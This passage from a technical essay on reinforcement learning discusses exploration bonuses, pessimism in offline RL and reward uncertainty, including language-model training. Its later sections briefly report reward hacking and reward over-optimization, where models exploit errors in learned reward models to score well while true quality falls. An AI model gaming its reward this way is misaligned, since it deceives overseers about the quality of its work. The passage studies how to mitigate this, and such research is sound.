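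Henaff and colleagues tried two bonuses based on the agent's position. The *lifetime* bonus was 1/√n, where n was the number of visits to that position over all of training. The *episode* bonus was 1 for the first visit in the current episode and 0 afterwards. They also varied how many different maps the agent encountered.

| Maps in training | Reward with lifetime bonus | Reward with episode bonus |
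|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifetime bonus raised the agent's score from almost nothing to nearly perfect on a single map, but it became useless when the maps kept changing. The agent had visited the top-left corner of so many maps that the corner no longer earned much of a bonus, even on a new map.

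But the episode bonus scored 0.10 on average in a maze of corridors with a single fixed map, against 0.96 for the lifetime bonus. Every corridor offers the same number of first visits per episode, so an agent can collect the full episode bonus by walking down the same dead end every episode. The lifetime bonus for that corridor runs out, so the agent moves on to another.

The lifetime bonus also recovered on ever-changing rooms, scoring 0.99, when it counted the game's text messages instead of positions. A message that a door has opened indicates progress on any map. So the benefit of seeking novelty depends heavily on whether situations that the novelty signal treats as alike actually have similar prospects.

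### Exploration bonuses for language models

Training a language model to solve mathematics problems fits the assumptions well. A wrong answer to a practice problem uses only a little computing time, a program can check the final answer, and the model can try the same problem again. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question, the program marks them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, much as in the lava rooms.

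Training of this kind also tends to narrow the range of answers. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training usually raises pass@1, but for large k it often lowers pass@k below that of the *base model*, the model before this training. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that the narrowing begins during training. Given the same number of samples, the base model eventually solved more of the training questions than the model being trained. As the model being trained concentrated on correct answers to the questions it had solved, it also tried fewer different answers to the ones it hadn't.

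Song and colleagues gave each final answer a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the number of times the model had already given that answer to that question. They counted final answers because each question had fewer than 50 different ones on average, whereas almost every chain of reasoning is unique. The bonus helped the model solve more training questions, but it clearly improved test scores for only one of the two models, and only on the easier dataset.

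The researchers suspect that the bonus rewards returning to answers already known to be wrong. In a bandit problem, a second try is worthwhile because payoffs are noisy. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is always wrong, so one check removes all uncertainty, yet the bonus of 1/√n is still 0.5 after four tries. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus for an answer turns negative after the fourth try, so it first attracts the model to that answer and later repels it. This version improved test scores consistently across models and datasets.

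A bonus based on lifetime counts still doesn't ensure that the finished model gives varied answers, since a model can collect it by repeating one rare answer throughout a group. Song and colleagues' alternative works like an episode bonus, penalizing answers that recur within the current group. On questions the model hadn't yet solved, groups of eight contained 5.4 different answers on average, against 4.8 under ordinary GRPO. On solved questions, the average was 2.3 under both methods. The alternative solved fewer questions during training than the version based on lifetime counts, but its pass@k for large k was higher at the end.

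Counting final answers works only when there are few of them. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead use the model's own internal activations to judge which answers are alike. They average the activations over an answer to get a list of numbers h, and set

u = hᵀΣ⁻¹h

where Σ is the sum of hhᵀ over all the answers in the group, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The value is high when an answer points in a direction that few others share. If the answers fell into completely separate types, u would be roughly 1/n, where n is the number of answers of that type.

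On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, a model trained with this bonus did as well with 80 samples as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. The loss of diversity disappeared, with pass@k matching or exceeding the base model's at large k, though it fell slightly at low k. Tuyls and colleagues also used the signal without training, to pick a varied subset from a large pool of answers. Strong models almost always benefited, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations don't reliably show which answers really differ. The method also failed on answers sampled with a lot of added randomness, probably because incoherent text looks novel too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* has since reused the bonus, with a weight of 0.1, on tasks that no program can check, where incoherent answers are harder to screen out.

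In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting whole chains of reasoning by sorting them into cells according to their content. Most chains landed in the same few cells, so the counts were useless. They switched to a measure of surprise, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

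The gains are modest, and small tests make them look more precise than they are. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which rewards variety within a group of answers, reports its largest gain, 6.7 points in pass@32, on AIME 2025. That exam has 30 questions, so the gain amounts to two more questions solved. Song, Tuyls, Dai and their colleagues all trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the much larger models in commercial use.

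Other experiments found no benefit or a loss. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), adding a random network distillation bonus to the reward lowered average mathematics accuracy in tests with weights from 0.25 to 2. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model that searches for information over several steps. With ordinary training, the model became able to solve five new problems and lost the ability to solve one. With a novelty bonus, it gained four and lost three. The comparison isn't fair because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. There may also have been little to gain from the bonus, because the base model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem.

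### Does a bonus change the goal?

An agent that maximizes reward plus λu has a different goal from one that maximizes reward alone, and may learn a different policy. UCB1 largely avoids this problem because it uses the bonus only to choose what to try. The averages it records contain only real rewards, so anyone can read off the best action at the end. Methods that add the bonus to the reward mix the two in a single value estimate.

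The mixture is harmless in the long run if u goes to zero. A lifetime count takes care of this by itself, but an episode bonus starts afresh with every episode, and Tuyls and colleagues' bonus with every group of answers. The designer then has to reduce λ. Dai and colleagues compared several schedules for doing so:

| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
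| Falling in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then cut abruptly | 50.6% |

The whole benefit vanished when the exploration bonus had a constant weight. The best schedule kept exploration strong early in training, then removed the bonus so that the agent trained only on the real reward.

Designers can also stop the bonus from competing with the reward. Dai and colleagues cap it at a fraction of the reward's size, so it can never turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a gain. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus only for correct answers, and a larger one when the reasoning is unusual by the standards of a frozen copy of the model. A model can't get this bonus by writing nonsense. But it also gets no bonus on a question it has never answered correctly, so the method preserves variety among solutions without helping the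 model find the first one.

The other reply is to explore with one policy and keep another. Wahab and colleagues let their agent act on value plus bonus while it learns the values of a second policy that ignores the bonus. However, learning about one policy from another's actions can be unstable with neural networks, and Wahab and colleagues can't guarantee that the learning converges. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that separating the two policies has stabilized training in other areas of reinforcement learning and suggests doing the same for language models.

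*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* tested the idea with two language models, an explorer trained with the novelty bonus and a student that learns from the explorer. The student did not inherit the explorer's loss of accuracy, even when the bonus had a weight of 2. On the smaller model (1.7 billion parameters), several weights produced a better student than ordinary training, and a weight of about 0.5 was best. The explorer got worse with any amount of bonus, but that does no harm as long as the explorer only answers practice problems.

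## When novelty should repel: choosing from fixed data

An agent with a fixed dataset cannot test a promising estimate by trying the action. This matters more because choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to favor estimates that are too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a dataset covers 21 actions whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. One action is worth 1.0 and has 400 trials, so its average has a standard error of 0.05. The other twenty are worth 0.5 and have four trials each, so their averages have a standard error of 0.5. Each average is unbiased, but the highest of the twenty is about 1.43 on average, because it usually belongs to an action whose few trials turned out well by chance. An agent that takes the action with the highest average picks one of the worse actions about 96% of the time.

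Subtracting two standard errors from every average lowers the lucky action's 1.43 to 0.43 and the well-tested action's 1.0 to 0.90. With this penalty, the agent picks the good action about 95% of the time.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so picking the option with the highest estimate leads to overestimating its value, even though each estimate is unbiased. The effect grows with the number of options, and with twenty the average is 1.87.

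Smith and Winkler's remedy was a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward the value expected before seeing the data, and pulls harder on noisier estimates. If actions of this kind are typically worth 0.5, give or take 0.25, the adjustment turns the lucky 1.43 into 0.69 and the well-tested 1.0 into 0.98. It also raises noisy estimates below 0.5, which a penalty never does. A penalty is cruder, but it doesn't require the designer to know what such actions are typically worth.

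An online agent soon escapes the curse. After four more trials, the lucky action's average will typically have dropped to about 0.97, and the agent switches to another action. Only about three of the twenty bad actions start with averages above 1.0, so the agent gets perhaps a dozen mediocre results before ruling them out. An offline agent never runs those trials, so its finished policy takes the bad action every time someone uses it.

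The problem gets worse when decisions come in sequence. Standard value learning updates the value of a recorded action toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. Each update therefore tends to select an overestimated value and pass it to the step before, where it can be selected again. A neural network also assigns values to actions missing from the data, and the data can't correct those values when they are too high.

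### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, showed how much a penalty can achieve in such problems. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, is essentially UCB-VI with the sign of the bonus reversed. It handles tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and it works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it

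1. estimates from the records the reward plus the value of the next state,
2. subtracts a penalty Γ,
3. cuts the result off at zero and at the most reward the remaining steps could bring, and
4. takes the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value.

The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate in the first step is within Γ of the answer that the true rewards and dynamics would give. If it is, then

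shortfall ≤ 2 × (Γ at step 1 + Γ at step 2 + … + Γ at step H)

where the shortfall is the optimal policy's value minus the learned policy's, and the penalties are the average ones that the *optimal* policy would meet along its path.

The proof is short when there is only one step. The chosen action is worth at least its score, because the penalty covers any overestimate. Its score is at least the best action's score, because the agent picked it. The best action's score is at most 2b below its true value, where b is that action's penalty, because its estimate can be b too low and the agent then subtracts another b. In the 21-action example, the best action has b = 0.10, so the agent can lose at most 0.20. Every other action would lose it 0.5, so it must pick the best one. This proof requires all the penalties to cover their errors at once, and two standard errors is slightly too narrow to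 guarantee that for 21 actions. The theorem therefore uses wider penalties, which grow slowly with the number of estimates they have to cover.

With a bonus, the same argument also limits the loss to 2b, but b is now the uncertainty of the action the agent chose. This is fine online, because choosing the action shrinks its b. With a fixed dataset, b never shrinks, and an optimistic agent favours actions with a large b. A pessimistic agent's loss depends instead on the uncertainty of the best action, no matter how many poorly tested alternatives there are.

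The dataset therefore only has to cover good behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an overview of the theory, contrasts this with guarantees for algorithms that don't use pessimism, which need data on every policy the agent might consider. A hospital's records can't cover every policy, since doctors avoid treatments they believe to be harmful, but they may well cover the good ones. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which recorded treatments are good, because a good treatment with plenty of data gets a high score.

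Jin and colleagues also worked out the penalty for problems in which rewards and dynamics are linear in a known list of features. It is a constant times the square root of the quantity Tuyls and colleagues use as an exploration bonus for language models, computed here from those features over the recorded steps. If the data cover the optimal path well, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it.

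If the data miss part of the optimal path, the penalty there can be as large as all the reward still to come, in which case the guarantee places no useful limit on the loss. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove this part of the loss. Steier concludes that when coverage is poor, it is better to report a range for a policy's value and delay deployment until more data arrive.

The guarantee also holds only if Γ covers the errors, which nobody can promise for a neural network. Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, scores actions by the mean estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and calls this only a decision rule. Treating the score as a true lower bound on the action's value requires additional statistical assumptions.

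### Where to subtract the penalty

Turning this into a deep-learning algorithm is harder than it looks. Exploration methods add a bonus to the reward, but Rezaeifar and colleagues point out that subtracting the bonus in an offline method would do almost nothing.

The obvious version updates the value of a recorded action a in state s toward

reward − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where b is the novelty signal. But s and a come from the dataset, so b(s, a) is close to zero. The danger lies in the last term, where the maximum runs over all possible next actions, including ones that nobody recorded. Suppose the next state has a recorded action with a value of 1.0 and b = 0.01, and an unrecorded one with an inflated value of 5.0 and b = 6. With a reward of 0, b(s, a) = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the update aims for −0.01 + 0.9 × 5.0, or 4.49. The penalty has taken off 0.01.

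Rezaeifar and colleagues instead subtract b from the value of the next action, inside the maximum, much as Yang and colleagues do in their offline formula. The unrecorded action now scores −1.0 and the recorded one 0.99, so the update's target is 0.89. The agent also maximizes Q − b when it picks actions.

If an agent could compute exact values for every state and action, the two versions would produce the same policies. The second version's Q equals the first's plus b, so subtracting b when choosing an action gives the same ranking. The versions differ only because an offline agent updates just the state-action pairs in its dataset, so the first version never applies the penalty to pairs outside the dataset, where it is needed.

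The derivation also connects novelty penalties to an older family of offline methods, which keep the agent close to the *behaviour policy*, the policy that generated the data. Take the novelty signal and build a policy π_b from it that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−b/τ), so familiar actions are likely and novel ones are not. Now let an agent π maximize

average Q − τ × KL(π ‖ π_b)

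where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Writing out the KL term turns this into the average of Q − b, plus τ times the randomness of π, plus a term that doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. As τ goes to zero, the randomness term vanishes and only Q − b matters. A novelty penalty is thus a limiting case of staying close to a model of the behaviour policy.

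However, it can be less restrictive than imitation. If b is near zero for everything in the records and high elsewhere, the agent can freely choose a recorded action that the behaviour policy rarely took.

Rezaeifar and colleagues used their autoencoder's reconstruction error as b because random network distillation had seemed too weak in their tests. They compared the resulting agent on D4RL with plain imitation of the records and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains the value network to give low values to actions outside the data.

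| Method | Locomotion, mean of 12 datasets | Hand manipulation, mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| CQL | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| Novelty penalty | 50.3 | 42.6 |

The reported standard deviations for the novelty penalty are about 8 points, so the two pessimistic methods are tied. Both clearly beat imitation on locomotion, where many datasets come from mediocre or random policies. On manipulation, their margin over imitation is small. Rezaeifar and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of penalty weights for each group of tasks and kept the best-scoring one. The best of 25 noisy results is also subject to the optimizer's curse, so the true averages are probably a little lower.

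### Penalties inside a learned world

An agent can also train a world model on its dataset and then practise inside that model. Subtracting the penalty from the reward does work here, because the simulated steps include actions that are not in the dataset.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy on imagined experience in which every reward is

r − λu

with u an estimate of the world model's error for that state and action. They derive λ from what a modelling error can cost. If the model gets the next state wrong, the agent may end up with a different amount of future reward, and with rewards of at most r_max that amount is at most r_max/(1 − γ). Multiplying by γ, since the loss starts one step later, gives λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ). If u is never smaller than the true error, the policy's penalized value in the imagined world is a lower limit on its value in the real one. Their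 guarantee has the same form as Jin and colleagues': the learned policy does at least as well as any other policy minus twice that policy's accumulated penalties. The behaviour policy stays where the model is accurate, so the learned policy should at least roughly match it.

This λ is very conservative. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it equals 99, so a modelling error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues set λ by hand. Their u is the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts, which is not guaranteed to bound the true error.

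Adding the penalty raised the algorithm's score on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets and its average from about 24 to 37. Two other tasks are more telling because the agent could solve them only by going beyond the behavior in the data. In one, the data showed a simulated animal learning to run, and the new task rewarded jumping while running. In the other, a four-legged robot had learned to run straight ahead and now had to run at an angle of 30 degrees.

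| | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| Best method that stays near recorded actions | 1,070 | 2,333 |
| World model, no penalty | 2,971 | 14 |
| World model with penalty (MOPO) | 4,017 | 2,531 |

The agent with the penalty outscored every recorded episode, so penalizing unfamiliarity need not confine an agent to what others have done. The agent still chooses an unfamiliar option when it expects the gain to exceed the penalty. On the second task, the agent without a penalty failed almost completely.

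*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp boundary where MOPO uses a graded penalty. It marks a state-action pair as known only if the world model's predictions there are guaranteed to be accurate within a set tolerance. Any unknown pair sends the imagined agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. R-max, described in the previous section, makes the same split but sends unknown pairs to an imaginary state with the *maximum* reward. Kidambi and colleagues cite R-max as a precursor and say that nobody had previously used it for pessimism.

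With plenty of data and a good planner, MOReL's remaining shortfall is at most

2R/(1 − γ) × average of γᵀ

where R is the largest possible reward and T is the step at which the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, an optimal policy that stays on known ground for 500 steps limits the loss to about 1.3, out of a possible 100. If it leaves after 100 steps, the limit is about 73. Missing data on the early part of a good path therefore hurt far more than missing data on its later part.

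A sharp boundary treats slightly unfamiliar actions the same as completely unfamiliar ones. Yu, Thomas and colleagues suggest that a graded penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground. A boundary based on where the model is guaranteed to be accurate may also exclude many places where the model is accurate but nobody can prove it.

Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined episode at the boundary with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. Ending the episode this way deters an agent only if continuing would have earned it positive reward. In a task where every step gives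 a negative reward, stopping at zero would be attractive.

### When optimism wins on fixed data

Pessimism's guarantees make it look like the only sensible rule for fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that it isn't. They study rules that pick the action with the highest

average reward + α/√n

which is the common form with α as the novelty weight. They judge each rule by its worst case over all problems with the same numbers of trials. For k actions, every α from −√(2 log(k/δ)) to +√(2 log(k/δ)), where δ is a suitably small number, is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. This range includes a strongly pessimistic rule, a strongly optimistic one and the *greedy* rule, which ignores uncertainty.

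The reason is that the worst case always depends on the action with the fewest trials. The data aren't enough to tell whether that action is excellent or poor, so a pessimist misses it if it is excellent and an optimist may take it if it is poor.

The 21-action example shows how much the rules can differ on particular problems. The second row of the table below reverses the numbers of trials, so the action worth 1.0 has four trials and the twenty worth 0.5 have 400 each. Each entry is the chance that the agent picks the best action when it adds or subtracts two standard errors.

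| Data | Optimistic | Greedy | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action well tested, the rest barely tested | 0% | 4% | 95% |
| Best action barely tested, the rest well tested | over 99% | 79% | 16% |

Optimism works better when the records show that none of the well-tested options is good. If a laboratory has thoroughly tested nineteen catalysts, found them all mediocre, and tried a twentieth only briefly, it has good reason to choose the twentieth, even if it has no time for another experiment.

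Xiao and colleagues do find an argument for pessimism, which is that the cases favouring it are more common. Pessimism needs plenty of data on one good action, while optimism needs plenty of data on *all* the actions that are worse than some good one. If the data thoroughly cover a random five of ten actions, optimism can have the better guarantee for at most one of the 252 possible sets, the one containing the five worst actions. With only two actions, each rule does better half the time. In simulations with random sets of well-tested actions, the share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

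Real datasets aren't random samples of this kind. The people who produce them usually choose actions they believe to be good, which helps a pessimist further. If actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints, no dataset can rule out all the bad ones. An optimist would then choose from infinitely many untested actions, guided mostly by the network's errors.

Online, some bandit algorithms come close to the best achievable result on each individual problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this with fixed data. Any rule that does as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than a suitable rule on another. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' claim that pessimism is optimal, because they measure a rule's loss against how well the data cover the optimal policy. Xiao and colleagues prove something similar for bandits.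 A pessimistic agent's loss stays close to the error one would make in estimating the best action's value, while an optimistic or greedy agent's loss can be far larger.

So the case for pessimism depends on which failures a designer can accept. A pessimist does well whenever the data contain good evidence about the best action, and fails when they contain little. That failure is usually the more acceptable one for a policy that will treat patients, but it is the wrong one to accept in the catalyst example.

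### Too much pessimism

A penalty of the wrong size can do as much harm as one with the wrong sign. Penalties can become too large when an agent applies them at every step. As the previous section described for bonuses, this exaggerates the uncertainty of a chain of H independent rewards by a factor of √H. An agent that subtracts a standard error at each of ten steps therefore subtracts about three times too much, which can make a good long route look worse than a poor short one.

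MOPO's one loss to its unpenalized version shows how severe the problem can be. On a hopping-robot dataset that mixed expert runs with weaker ones, imitation scored 111.9, the world model without a penalty 56.0 and MOPO 23.7. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often can't match an expert whose decisions are in the dataset, even though in theory a well-calibrated penalty should lead only to safe improvements on the behaviour policy. Upadhyay's walking task, on which a penalty weight of zero beat a weight of 1, is a milder example.

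Similarly, CQL's performance is highly sensitive to the setting that controls how conservative it is, according to *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). (The λ in the title is not the novelty weight.) The paper's own method updates values from several recorded steps at a time, so each value depends more on recorded rewards and less on an estimate that the algorithm has pushed down. On D4RL, this method consistently did better than single-step methods and was much less sensitive to the setting.

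A more radical proposal is to drop the penalty and deal with overestimation differently. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach, which *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) develops into a general position. The agent considers many possible worlds that agree on the recorded data and differ elsewhere, and looks for the policy that does best on average across them. An unrecorded action is good in some of these worlds and bad in others, so it is neither forbidden nor attractive in itself. The policy can also remember what has happened since deployment, so it can try an uncertain action, see the result and change course. It tries such an action when the expected benefit of finding out is larger than the expected loss.

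Without a penalty, inflated values return, but Ni and colleagues report that long imagined sequences can limit them. The agent still needs to estimate the value of what comes after a sequence ends, but discounting gives that estimate less weight the later it comes. With a discount of 1% per step, an error in the estimate has 99% of its full weight after one step and 37% after a hundred. Longer sequences also make the agent rely on its world model for longer, so this works only if the model stays accurate over many steps.

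They object to pessimism mainly for policies that keep learning after deployment, because an action that offline training has nearly eliminated is hard to recover later. For a fixed policy, they accept much of the case for caution, particularly when the stakes are high, and they think some conservatism may be necessary even for a policy that adapts. The penalty is also still useful. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the actions used in training by the lower end of each action's estimated value range, and this improved several existing offline methods.

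Heavy caution in offline training can even make a later stage of training more dangerous. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, using three levels of conservatism. They then trained each version further, online, to score well with a group of learned reward models, and tracked its true accuracy on school mathematics problems. The more conservative the offline training had been, the more damage the model did by exploiting errors in the reward models. With only three levels, a perfect rising order would occur by chance one time in six. Conservatism in this experiment also meant staying close to the original model and did not involve any measure of novelty.

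## When the reward itself is uncertain

A household robot that throws out a pile of old letters for the first time can learn that the letters end up in the bin and the desk is clear. But it doesn't learn whether the owner wanted to keep them unless the owner tells it.

The last two sections mostly assumed that each experience includes its true reward, whether the agent acts or learns from records. A single trial then shows both what an action does and how good the result is. If nobody reports the result's true value, a trial shows only what the action does. Visit counts are then misleading, because u falls almost to zero for an outcome the agent has produced a thousand times, even if nobody has ever judged it.

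### Rewards that the agent never sees

Counting only the outcomes that somebody has judged creates the opposite problem. If a reward stays hidden, the count stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so an optimistic agent can keep trying the same action forever. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) warn that optimism can then produce poor behaviour without reducing the uncertainty.

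In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) model uncertainty about the reward with a *monitor*, which either shows the agent the true reward or hides it. The monitor might be a human supervisor who sometimes leaves the room, which stops the feedback but doesn't change the task. If a reward never becomes visible, no amount of data can show whether it is high or low. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

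At first, the agent can't tell a permanently hidden reward from one it merely hasn't seen yet. If it assumed the worst from the start, it might never look. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent earns a bonus for trying actions whose reward it has never seen. After n failed attempts, the main part of the bonus is

1 − exp(−b/n)

where b sets the level of confidence. This is an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal the reward. With b = 3, it is 63% after three failures and 1% after 300. In "optimize" episodes, the agent adds ordinary exploration bonuses but assigns the minimum to any reward it has never seen. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the agent gradually stops looking.

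One test used a grid with a treasure worth 1 and several cells with a reward of -10 that the agent could never observe. To see any other reward, the agent had to switch on a monitor, which reduced its total reward by 0.2 per step and, in the harder version, worked only 5% of the time. An agent using the new algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the cells with unobservable rewards, though it would also have avoided them if they had contained a second treasure. The best earlier algorithm kept visiting those cells because it couldn't correct its random initial guess about their value. Across 48 benchmarks, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

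### Inverse reward design

A hidden reward is easier to notice than a reward value that nobody thought about, because its absence is visible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass, and the robot behaves well. When the robot later encounters lava, the reward function returns an arbitrary value for it, so the robot may drive straight in.

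Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the environment she had in mind. Suppose the reward of a path is wᵀφ, where φ lists the path's features, such as the number of cells of each terrain, and w holds the weight of each feature. The designer writes the weights w̃. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths that the robot takes in the *training* environment when it follows w̃. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by the true weights w*:

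P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(k w*ᵀφ̃)

Here k measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(k wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the probability before seeing the written reward, and Z(w) adds up exp(k wᵀφ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, each with its own φ.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot learns from the written reward that dirt is better than grass, but if P(w) treats the weights as independent, its beliefs about lava don't change.

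This uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, each step reduces the reward by 1, and a route through one lava cell is two steps shorter than the way around. The average weight on lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes average reward takes the lava route and expects 2 more reward than it would get by going around. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning with the average over many possible rewards is the same as planning with one average reward, which ignores everything the robot inferred about the spread.

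The robot therefore also uses *risk-averse planning*: it draws a sample of weights from its beliefs and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. In the example, this makes the lava route score 8 lower than the way around. The inference supplies something like u, but making λ negative is a separate decision.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every option's reward doesn't change the decision when there is a single known reward, but it can change the worst case if the constant differs between the sampled rewards. If the designer describes one option with all features equal to zero, that option scores 0 under every sampled reward. Any alternative that scores below 0 under even one sample then loses to it, so what counts as safe depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and found that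 the average features from the training environment worked best, which means the robot measures each plan against familiar behaviour.

The experiment measured how often the robot entered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered it much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. A second version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed on every training map. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The designer's reward might rely on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

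These robots had a feature that indicated lava directly, which a real robot would lack. In a harder version, each cell produced only 50 noisy numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of the three known terrains. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. All the methods did worse when the reward instead used the output of a classifier that recognized only those three terrains. The classifier could label a lava cell as a target before the inference began, leaving the robot little evidence that the label was wrong.

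The method also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. They expected that using the inferred uncertainty well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Reward over-optimization

Designers of language models rarely write a reward by hand. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model r on the choices. The usual assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*, is that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model π then trains to maximize

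J(r, π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this training and β controls how close π stays to it.

A language model trained against a reward model keeps writing new answers and getting scores for them, as in online learning. But the problem is offline with respect to the reward, because the reward model learned from a fixed set of human judgments. If the reward model overrates an answer, writing that answer again earns the same inflated score. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the reward model's errors.

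The result is *reward over-optimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the true quality of the answers levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023 by using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, typical symptoms are repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people judge poor.

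### Value-incentivized preference optimization

If people judge new answers during training, the problem becomes online again and exploration can help. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses one method, VPO, for both the online and offline cases, changing only a sign. VPO avoids computing u, which is very hard for large language models, by biasing the reward estimate itself.

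Let ℓ(r) measure how badly a reward r fits the human comparisons, and let J*(r) be the highest value of J(r, π) that any policy could reach if r were correct. The reward estimate is the r that minimizes

online: ℓ(r) − α J*(r)

offline: ℓ(r) + α J*(r)

where α is positive. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, online training chooses one that promises a lot, and offline training chooses one that promises little. Suppose people have compared answers A and B many times but have never seen C, and the scale is set so that A scores 0. The value of r for C has no effect on ℓ, so J* alone decides it. Online training raises C's reward, so the model tries C and people judge it. Offline training lowers C's reward, and the model leaves C alone. The data on A and B resist such changes, so uncertainty matters here even though the algorithm never calculates it.

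The scale needs fixing because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Without a fixed scale, the algorithm could raise J* by adding the same number to every reward. Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero for answers from some fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal. This requirement also makes the method easy to run. For the policy π that is optimal for r,

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + v(x)

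where x is the prompt, y is the answer and v(x) is the same for all answers to x. The average of v(x) over prompts is J*(r). If one averages both sides over answers from π_cal, the left side is zero, so

J*(r) = −β × average over π_cal of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

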